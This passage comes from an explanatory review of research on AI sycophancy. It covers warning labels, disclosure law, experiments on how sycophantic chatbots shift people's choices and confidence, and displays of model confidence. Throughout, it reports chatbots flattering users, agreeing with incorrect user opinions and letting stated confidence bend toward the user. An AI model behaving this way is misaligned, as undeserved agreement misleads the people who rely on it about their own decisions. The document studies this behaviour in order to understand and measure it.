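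Motive may matter more, because a campaign that orders a chatbot to hide its purpose is plainly trying to get something from the user, whereas a chatbot that agrees too readily has no obvious aim for the user to resent. The warnings also differed in timing. Participants in both persuasion studies saw them before the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues showed a banner during it. An experiment that gave both kinds of warning in the same way could separate these explanations.

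Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly change trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. The result rules out a large loss of stated trust, but people can report the same trust as before and still dismiss a sound argument in their next conversation with an AI. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

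*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics. The disclosures reduced the manipulative AI's effect on people's beliefs. They also lowered its ethics ratings by 0.85 standard deviations and its capability ratings by 0.52. General trust in AI fell both among people who saw the disclosures and in the control group, who did not. But the final ratings came after a debriefing, so the control group may have lost trust because of what they learned there rather than because of the conversation.

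### What disclosure laws require

Many disclosure rules are meant to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, but this information made no detectable difference in these experiments. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it as requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a California measure on companion chatbots and a New York bill to protect minors as examples of lawmakers' interest in labels.

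AI labels probably fail to reduce influence because most people already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group correctly said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one. The law can still serve its other purpose of preventing chatbots from passing as people.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that rules for persuasive AI should also cover its purpose, much as EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to name the sponsor. This would be hard to apply to ordinary sycophancy. A campaign can publish the instructions it gave its chatbot, but if an assistant became too agreeable during training, its developer may have no such instruction to publish. The developer could instead report how often the assistant gives undeserved agreement in tests, but users would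 have to work out what that rate means for their own conversation.

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden et al., 2026) describes a case in which a German court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court rejected this, finding that nothing had indicated to readers that the content was unreliable. The case concerned false statements, but Google's argument would also be weak for sycophancy, since the AI in these experiments still influenced people who had read an explicit warning.

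### Whether warnings cost users good advice

A short lesson can make people reject correct advice without protecting them from bad advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were wrong.

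In Puppart and Aru's study, students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this. It also made students ignore more of the correct recommendations, which the study could detect only because it included correct advice. The recommendations did not depend on what students already thought, so the result is about AI errors in general rather than sycophancy specifically. The prompt training that Koyuturk and colleagues tested improved what the AI said but did not necessarily change how people weighed it.

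In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, every participant got a sycophantic AI. If a warning had made people ignore the chatbot completely, it would have looked successful, even if they would also have ignored a justified criticism. In the earlier café example, an owner who discounts only agreement and one who discounts everything are both 70% sure of the plan after the assistant agrees. They differ only after an objection, when the first is 16% sure and the second 44%. An experiment in which the AI always agrees therefore cannot distinguish calibrated discounting from blanket discounting.

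A better experiment would use questions with known answers, or disputes that an independent panel has judged. Participants would first give their own answer and say how sure they were. Researchers would then randomly assign who saw a warning and whether the AI's reply came from a sycophantic or an honest model. The honest model would sometimes agree and sometimes object, and both the participants and the AI would sometimes be wrong. A useful warning would reduce the confidence people gain from agreement without changing their response to objections. Comparison with a group that received no reply would show how much confidence the AI had added.

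Such an experiment would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. If each person saw only one reply, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all, to detect a difference of that size between a warning's effect on agreement and its effect on objections. They would need fewer if each person saw several replies, but participants might then work out from the replies how often the AI agrees, and the warning would no longer be their only reason for suspicion.

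## Do people's decisions show that they correct for AI sycophancy?

People can make better decisions after talking to a sycophantic AI, but this does not prove that they correct for its sycophancy. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured each person's leaning but still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. They may have expected the slant and allowed for it, or the chatbot's useful information may have outweighed the slant without any correction. On a puzzle where the AI's examples gave little useful information, people became more confident in wrong answers.

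### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had used in an earlier study. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect participants' pay.

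For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either chose straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. A ready-made opening message stated their leaning, and participants sent it unedited in 86% of conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann designed the baseline version of the chatbot to resemble ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Everyone made some decisions alone and some with each version, without knowing that the versions differed in sycophancy. This produced about 10,000 conversations and 5,000 decisions made without a chatbot.

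The main measure was divergence, the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. In one task, people had $3 and could send any of it to a stranger. Suppose that, without a chatbot, those leaning towards generosity send $1.80 on average and those leaning against it send $0.60, a gap of $1.20. If a chatbot encourages each group's leaning and they send $2.00 and $0.40, their choices have diverged, because the gap is now $1.60, whereas sending $1.70 and $0.70 would mean they had converged, with a gap of $1.00.

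The table shows the results across all tasks. Changes are relative to decisions made without a chatbot, in standard deviations:

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards a higher choice | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning towards a lower choice | +0.10 | +0.02 |
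| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the baseline version closed about a fifth of it. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged. Participants were not immune to sycophancy, since adding more of it removed most of the convergence.

The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The gap grew by a marginally significant amount in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

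Three tasks with only two options may exaggerate the average convergence. If a conversation merely confuses people, some will switch sides at random, bringing the two groups' averages closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's stated certainty about the best option, convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Confusion does not explain the whole effect, because the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in the seven tasks with a correct answer.

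### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the baseline chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to make choices diverge, and only 10% expected convergence at least as large as the 0.13 found with the adjusted measure. Conlon and Schwardmann drew attention to sycophancy before asking about its effects, which may have made respondents more pessimistic.

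Even among the researchers who predicted convergence, nearly three-quarters implied a different reason for it, because they expected sycophancy to backfire and a more sycophantic chatbot to bring choices closer together. The experiment showed the opposite. Only 2.4% of all the researchers predicted both that the baseline chatbot would make choices converge and that extra sycophancy would work against this.

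### Whether other chatbots are similar

Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with 102 other models, including those behind the main chat products in September 2026, suggests that the baseline chatbot was not unusually balanced. If it had been, we could learn little about ordinary use from the result. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but about three-quarters were less slanted than the baseline chatbot, and none was as slanted as the more sycophantic version.

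This makes it plausible that ordinary assistants would also bring people's choices closer together on these tasks. But the comparison used only each model's first reply, so it could not show how the models would respond if a user argued back. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users argued back.

### How users could subtract the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model of users who correct for sycophancy. In the model, the AI has an honest estimate but shifts it towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect and combines the result with their own estimate.

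Suppose two people each plan to open a café on the same street. One expects 240 customers a day and the other expects 160. The AI's honest estimate is 200, but it shifts this by 20 towards each owner's view, reporting 220 to the optimist and 180 to the pessimist. If both owners expect a shift of 20, they can work out the honest estimate. If each then averages it with their own forecast, giving it a weight of 0.5, they end up expecting 220 and 180 customers. The gap between their forecasts shrinks from 80 to 40, as it would have with an honest AI.

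The general formula, with *w* for the weight on the AI's corrected estimate, is:

change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

With the same weight of 0.5, other slants and expectations give these results:

| Actual slant | Slant the owners expect | What the AI tells them | Their final estimates | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 220 and 180 | 220 and 180 | 40 |
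| 20 | 0 | 220 and 180 | 230 and 170 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 250 and 150 | 220 and 180 | 40 |
| 50 | 20 | 250 and 150 | 235 and 165 | 70 |
| 50 | 0 | 250 and 150 | 245 and 155 | 90 |

Only unexpected slant affects owners' final estimates, so the size of a slant they know about makes no difference. On this account, participants were used to ChatGPT and allowed for a similar slant in the baseline chatbot, but the more sycophantic version was more slanted than they expected.

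Under the model, users should also give the AI less weight when they are unsure how large its slant is, because they cannot fully remove a slant they cannot predict. But the model assumes that sycophancy only shifts the AI's estimate. If an assistant agrees automatically half the time, those replies do not reveal its actual estimate, and users cannot recover it by correcting for a slant.

### Convergence without any correction

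The table also shows that users can converge without correcting for sycophancy. If the slant is 20 and the owners expect none, the gap still shrinks from 80 to 60. The optimist hears 220, which is slanted upwards but below their own estimate of 240. Uncorrected slant pushes the owners apart only if it is larger than 40, because the AI then gives each owner a figure more extreme than their own.

The main results therefore fit two explanations. Participants may have discounted the chatbot's slant, or they may have taken its advice at face value and learned enough from it to outweigh the slant. Both explain why choices converged with the baseline chatbot and why they converged less when sycophancy was added. Conversations with more checkable facts were also associated with more convergence, but this fits both explanations too, since users need useful information in either case.

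People's responses to individual arguments don't settle the question either. Arguments for and against a person's leaning had roughly equal and opposite associations with their choices. Someone who discounted only agreement would have given opposing arguments more weight. But the equal weights are consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's model. A user who expects three supporting arguments and two opposing ones would treat that mix as neutral, and would respond equally to an extra argument on either side. The researchers did not assign individual arguments at random, so these associations may not be causal.

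### Do frequent users correct more?

Conlon and Schwardmann's best evidence for discounting is a comparison between frequent and infrequent AI users. With the baseline chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.29 standard deviations among the 1,029 people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.07 among the other 481. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the figures were 0.26 and 0.10, and the difference was still statistically significant. People who use AI often may have learned what slant to expect.

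However, people chose how often to use AI, so frequent users may have differed in other ways. They also rated the conversations as 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may simply have given the chatbot's advice more weight.

Results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit this simpler explanation better. The gap shrank by only 0.04 among frequent users and 0.01 among the others, so the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. But in the model, people who expect some slant should converge more than people who expect none, whichever version they use. In the café table, owners who expect a slant of 20 end up 20 customers closer than owners who expect none, whether the actual slant is 20 or 50.

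If frequent users just give the AI more weight, the difference between the groups could disappear. Suppose neither café owner expects any slant and the actual slant is 40. The AI then tells the optimist 240 and the pessimist 160, which is what each already thought, so neither changes their estimate, however much weight they give the AI.

Another comparison fits the discounting explanation better. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices converged by 0.12 among people who use AI for personal advice and diverged by 0.08 among those who do not, a significant difference. The people who use AI for advice may have been more familiar with strong sycophancy. But they chose to use AI this way, so the two groups may also differ in other ways, and a difference that appears in one of several comparisons may be due to chance.

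Participants showed no clear sign of learning to correct for sycophancy during the experiment. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, which is not a significant difference. They may already have known what to expect, or six or seven short conversations may have been too few to learn from. Feedback might have helped, as it did when Jones and colleagues told people whether an adviser had been right.

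Researchers could test this more directly by asking each participant to predict what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite leaning. They could compare these predictions with real conversations to see how much slant people expected. They could also tell some participants how slanted the chatbot was. People who already corrected for the slant would change their choices very little, while the choices of those who took the advice at face value should converge more.

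### A puzzle with selected examples

Batista and Griffiths found much less evidence of correction in their 2, 4, 6 puzzle, where the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, an AI told to confirm guesses might show them 8, 10, 12, while one told to contradict guesses might show them 2, 8, 14.

| Source of the sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
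|---|---|---|
| Random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| AI told to contradict each guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| AI told to confirm each guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An AI that picks examples to fit the guess would show 8, 10, 12 whether the rule was "goes up by two" or "all even". The example is equally likely under either rule, so someone who understood how the AI had chosen it would be no more confident afterwards. But participants who used ordinary GPT-5.1 became slightly more confident, and few found the rule. Participants did respond to contrary evidence, since their confidence collapsed when the random list didn't fit their guess, but they seem to have taken too little account of how the AI chose its examples.

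Participants may have partly discounted the AI's examples, so the small rise in confidence doesn't prove that they took them completely at face value. Confidence also had limited room to rise in the other groups. It fell by 57 points on average in the random-list group, so it must have started at 57 or higher.

The participants also had less reason to suspect the AI than someone asking for advice would. Batista and Griffiths introduced the task as a game in which the AI would help people discover a rule, so participants could naturally assume that it chose its examples fairly. Their mathematical model also assumes the user is unaware of the bias. The experiment therefore shows how selected examples can affect an unsuspecting user, but not whether someone who expected sycophancy would correct for it.

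In the random-list group, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. If the most confused people left, the remaining participants would have looked more successful than the whole group. These departures are unlikely to explain all of a fivefold difference.

### Political opinions

Political opinions may be harder to correct than choices about unfamiliar tasks, because people often care about being on the right side. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on four political topics, including gun control and abortion, in three experiments with 3,285 people in total. As Hedrih describes, one chatbot was told to affirm people's views and another to question them. In the first two experiments, some people used a chatbot with neither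 instruction. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.0 points. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. A chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

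People therefore did not fully correct for the sycophantic chatbot, at least when it was more slanted than usual. The result for the uninstructed chatbot is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's, since neither study found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. This result does not show that people discounted the chatbot's agreement, because the chatbot may have given them balanced information.

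### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared the AI with. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot looks almost harmless compared with deciding alone, because it changed the gap between opposite-leaning people by only −0.03. But it left that gap about 0.18 standard deviations wider than the baseline chatbot did, which makes it look harmful. In the study of political attitudes, people's attitudes were about 5 points more extreme with sycophantic chatbots than with disagreeable ones, but nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate.

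Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies about quarrels with critical ones, and Batista and Griffiths compared ordinary GPT-5.1 with unbiased examples. Neither study had a group that received no advice or further examples, so neither shows whether the AI was worse than no help. An AI can make people better informed than they would be alone and still be much worse than an impartial source.

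What people seem to prefer also depends on what the sycophantic AI is compared with. In several earlier experiments, people liked a sycophantic AI more than a critical one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale than the already agreeable baseline, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are small, but they suggest that people's liking for agreement has limits.

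The topic matters because the AI's information can outweigh its slant only if that information is useful. A chatbot can support a user's guess about a tax calculation and still explain how tax brackets work. In a quarrel, it usually has only one person's account. In the number puzzle, the examples were the main source of new information, so choosing them to fit the user's guess removed most of their value.

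Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identity. In their moral tasks, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero or from its effect in the other tasks. Many of the 30 decisions were also new to participants, who had stated a leaning only moments earlier and might have defended a long-held opinion more strongly.

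Studies can also disagree because they measure different outcomes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more sycophantic than the human ones, but also more trustworthy and convincing. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

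Human advice made no difference either, so this result may not mean that people resisted the AI's influence. The average could also have stayed the same because people shifted in opposite directions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot lowered choices by 0.11 in one group and raised them by 0.10 in the other, so the overall average would have barely changed.

Choices can also stay the same while confidence changes. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how confident they were that the best choice lay on a given side of a fixed midpoint. People with opposite leanings who had talked to the more sycophantic chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure than those who had decided alone, even though their choices had not diverged.

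The more sycophantic chatbot also made people surer of their final decisions. In tasks without a correct answer, it raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations, while the baseline chatbot raised it by 0.12. In tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 0.17 standard deviations but had no significant effect on errors after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, extra slant can shift a user's estimate but not make the user surer of it, so correcting for an expected slant does not explain this added certainty.

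## Do displays of model confidence help users judge when to rely on an AI?

Displays of model confidence can help people decide when to rely on an AI, but only if the confidence is a good guide to accuracy. When it is misleading, people tend to follow it anyway. None of the experiments described here used a sycophantic AI, and a model that shifts its answers towards the user's opinion may shift its stated confidence too.

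### Where the signals come from

An interface can signal confidence in four main ways:

| Signal | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The model's internal probabilities, its own estimate, or how consistently it gives the same answer | Of answers marked 80%, about 80% should be right |
| Hedged wording | One of those figures turned into a phrase, or a phrase the model produces unprompted | Answers with "I'm sure" should be right more often than answers with "I'm not sure" |
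| Refusal to answer (abstention) | A rule, such as withholding answers below a set confidence | The withheld answers should be wrong more often than the others |
| Statement of strengths and weaknesses | The AI's record on similar cases | Its accuracy on new cases of each type should match the statement |

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to obtain a confidence percentage. The first uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. These partly reflect the choice of wording, so a model may split probability between "rent" and "lease" even when it is certain of the amount. The second is to ask the model how confident it is, though the answer is often too high. The third is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree.

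Researchers check calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence. Suppose an AI marks 50 answers 90% and another 50 answers 60%. If 40 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the AI is 10 points overconfident in the first group and accurate in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

expected calibration error = (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 points

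Confidence scores can be calibrated without helping users decide which answers to doubt. For example, an AI that is right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every answer 70%. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

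### What the model's confidence reveals and users miss

Models' internal probabilities contain information that their ordinary replies do not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people and three models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o. Some participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. If the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3 for people and 1 for the models.

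Other participants saw explanations that varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They adjusted their estimates to the wording, but they also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

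However, their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the AI's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's.

### Percentages and highlighted words

Users disagree about what a confidence percentage means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One user assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

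Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with hedged or confident wording, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on people's opinions of the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions and intentions, so it does not show whether the indicators reduced overreliance or increased underreliance.

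Villavicencio and colleagues measured reliance directly. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could check the answers online before choosing their own. The table shows the estimated results for each display:

| Display of uncertainty | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
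|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words significantly increased agreement overall, and estimated agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. This looks like a change in response bias, with less underreliance but more overreliance. The single score seemed to increase both kinds of error, but these differences may be due to chance.

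The step-by-step scores barely changed agreement but made people check less. People clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, although the scores came from the same model as the answers.

Confidence percentages can help users judge when to rely on an AI if the percentages are informative and users learn how to read them. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), a simulated AI answered 60 questions about fictional facts, so its confidence was the only clue to its accuracy. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. Normally, right answers had a confidence of 45% to 85%, and wrong ones 20% to 55%. Participants judged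 89% of these answers correctly, close to the maximum of about 91% that the best possible rule could achieve, given that the ranges overlap.

After the first ten questions, another group saw five wrong answers marked with 70% to 100% confidence. They later judged only 78% of answers correctly, and their average bet was 5 cents instead of 7. Right answers marked with low confidence reduced people's bets less. When the confident errors were all in mathematics, people also bet less on trivia, though the drop was smaller.

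In a follow-up experiment, people who had seen five confident errors were again judging answers almost as accurately by the last 20 as people who had seen none (90% correct compared with 92%). But they still had less confidence in the display, betting 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8. These measures combine the errors of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so they do not separate overreliance from underreliance.

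### Hedged wording

People rely far more on answers that sound certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

Whether displays of confidence help depends on which answers the AI hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and could look things up. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

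People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw none. Their accuracy was 72.8% instead of 63.9%, close to the 74.2% for people who had no AI at all. The general wording had smaller effects that were not significant. Within each group that saw hedges, Kim and colleagues compared people's accuracy on answers with and without them:

| AI's wording | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
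|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The hedges reduced overreliance but also seemed to cause some underreliance. For the first-person wording, these rates give a d′ of 1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one, so people became warier but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

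That caution helped because the AI was wrong so often. On these estimates, the first-person hedge lowers users' accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and raises it by 8.4 points when the AI is wrong. Hedging at random would therefore make users less accurate if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for the general wording. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers could help even with a much more accurate AI.

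### Refusing to answer

An AI that declines to answer when it is unsure could prevent some overreliance by withholding bad advice. It may also change how people respond to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested the second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they made an initial choice, saw a recommendation with an explanation written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice.

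One group received advice every time. The other read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and it declined to advise on two of the first six decisions. In fact, the researchers chose those two at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions:

| Participants' view of their own expertise | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes abstained |
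|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, but the fall in reliance among people with lower self-rated expertise could be due to chance. The AI recommended a good option every time it gave advice, so abstention reduced underreliance among self-rated experts and may have increased it among the others. The experiment could not measure overreliance because there was no bad advice to follow.

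Among self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance of advice from the AI that always gave it fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment, although the advice was never wrong. With the AI that sometimes abstained, acceptance rose slightly, from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstaining spares these users some of the effort of weighing advice against their own judgement. These users did report less mental effort, but the researchers' analysis attributes only about 2 points of the increase in acceptance to this. Their confidence in the AI's recommendations did not change detectably, another case where stated trust did not change with behaviour.

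### Saying where the AI is strong and weak

An AI can also report how well it has done on similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 participants used details such as age, education and job to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a statistical model that was right on 80% of cases. To find the model's weak areas, the researchers trained a second model on its mistakes, which sorted people into groups. One group of participants saw the first model's accuracy for "similar individuals", while another saw its confidence as a percentage.

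The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 main cases. By design, its confidence and its record on similar people were low in half of these and misleadingly high in the other half. The table shows how each display changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing its prediction alone:

| | Confidence percentage | Record on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
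| Wrong prediction, low figure | × 0.6 | × 0.6 |
| Wrong prediction, high figure | × 2.8 | × 1.9 |

Both displays reduced underreliance. They reduced overreliance when the figure was low but increased it when the figure was high, so neither significantly changed how often people followed wrong predictions overall. Behzad and colleagues think the record on similar people helped slightly more than the percentage, but the difference was not significant.

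Participants who saw the percentage got 82.5% of cases right, and those who saw the record got 81.5%, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the prediction. Someone who followed every prediction would have scored 80%, only slightly less than participants who saw either display. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, which everyday chatbot users rarely do.

### When confidence bends to the user

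All these signals can fail with a sycophantic AI because the user's stated opinion can affect each of them. Suppose the café owner writes "I'm sure this is the right street" and asks for an opinion. The model's internal probabilities and its own estimate of its confidence both depend on that sentence. If the owner asks ten times and includes the sentence each time, the model may agree every time and appear completely consistent. A model that abstains when its confidence is low may also abstain less often once the owner has stated an opinion.

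In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed a model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, although an expert's opinion should count as stronger evidence.

A model's visible reasoning can also be sycophantic, so it is not an independent check on the model's stated confidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. When the user flatly stated a wrong answer, the rate of sycophantic reasoning ranged from 31% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 79% for GPT-5.4-Mini.

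*BASIL* (2025) directly measures changes in a model's confidence by comparing the probability it gives with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. It then checks whether the change brings the probability closer to what Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model gives the café a 50% chance of success, then raises this to 80% when the owner sounds keen. The odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1. Some increase could be justified, since the owner may know the street well, but a fourfold increase is justified only if the owner's enthusiasm is strong evidence that the café will succeed.

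The number a model gives may also differ from the confidence its wording conveys, so a display could show a steady 60% while the text beside it became more enthusiastic. Because of this possible mismatch, *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model defers to the user in its ordinary replies. Confidence can also drift during a conversation without any sycophancy. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies drift caused by the model's own earlier answers, using follow-up questions that neither agree nor disagree with those answers.

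### Why calibration is not enough

An AI that only repeats its users' answers would be perfectly calibrated if it gave the users' accuracy as its confidence. *PARROT* (2025) summarises earlier work by Sicilia and colleagues, in which mirroring the user sometimes improved a model's apparent calibration. They also proposed a correction that accounts for the user's behaviour.

An AI's confidence figure can mislead a user even when the AI is right to take the user's opinion into account. Suppose half of all café plans succeed, and the owner's own evidence raises the chance for this plan to 60%. The AI has no evidence of its own about the plan, so it would say 50% if it didn't know the owner's view. Once it knows that view, it reasonably says 60%. But if the owner treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, they count their own evidence twice, and their odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability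 of 69%.

An average can also hide the difference between agreement and disagreement. Suppose an AI marks 100 answers 80%:

| AI's answer | Number of answers | Number right |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Disagrees with it | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| All answers | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The AI passes the usual calibration test, but a user who trusts the confidence figure will believe its agreement too much and its objections too little. Developers could find this problem by checking calibration separately for agreements and objections.

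### What a useful signal would report

When an AI agrees with a user, a useful display would show how confident the model is without seeing the user's opinion. The system could remove the opinion from the question, ask the model again in a new conversation with no stored profile of the user, and show both confidence figures side by side. If the café plan gets 80% in the owner's conversation and 55% in the new one, the owner can see that much of the model's confidence depended on what they had told it.

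The difference between the two figures could reflect useful facts in the conversation as well as sycophancy. The system should keep these facts and remove only the user's opinion, which is difficult when the two are mixed. For example, someone describing a quarrel may never say they were right, but still leave out everything that counts against them.

Checking whether the new figure is well calibrated would also require known outcomes. Developers can get these for factual questions, and eventually for some business plans, but not for most quarrels. In a survey of 1,000 US AI users by Warren and colleagues, 58% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its advice about relationships and family. A confidence percentage on such advice would look as precise as one on a medical fact, but nobody could check whether advice marked 80% was right 80% of the time.

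## How can users get agreement that carries information?

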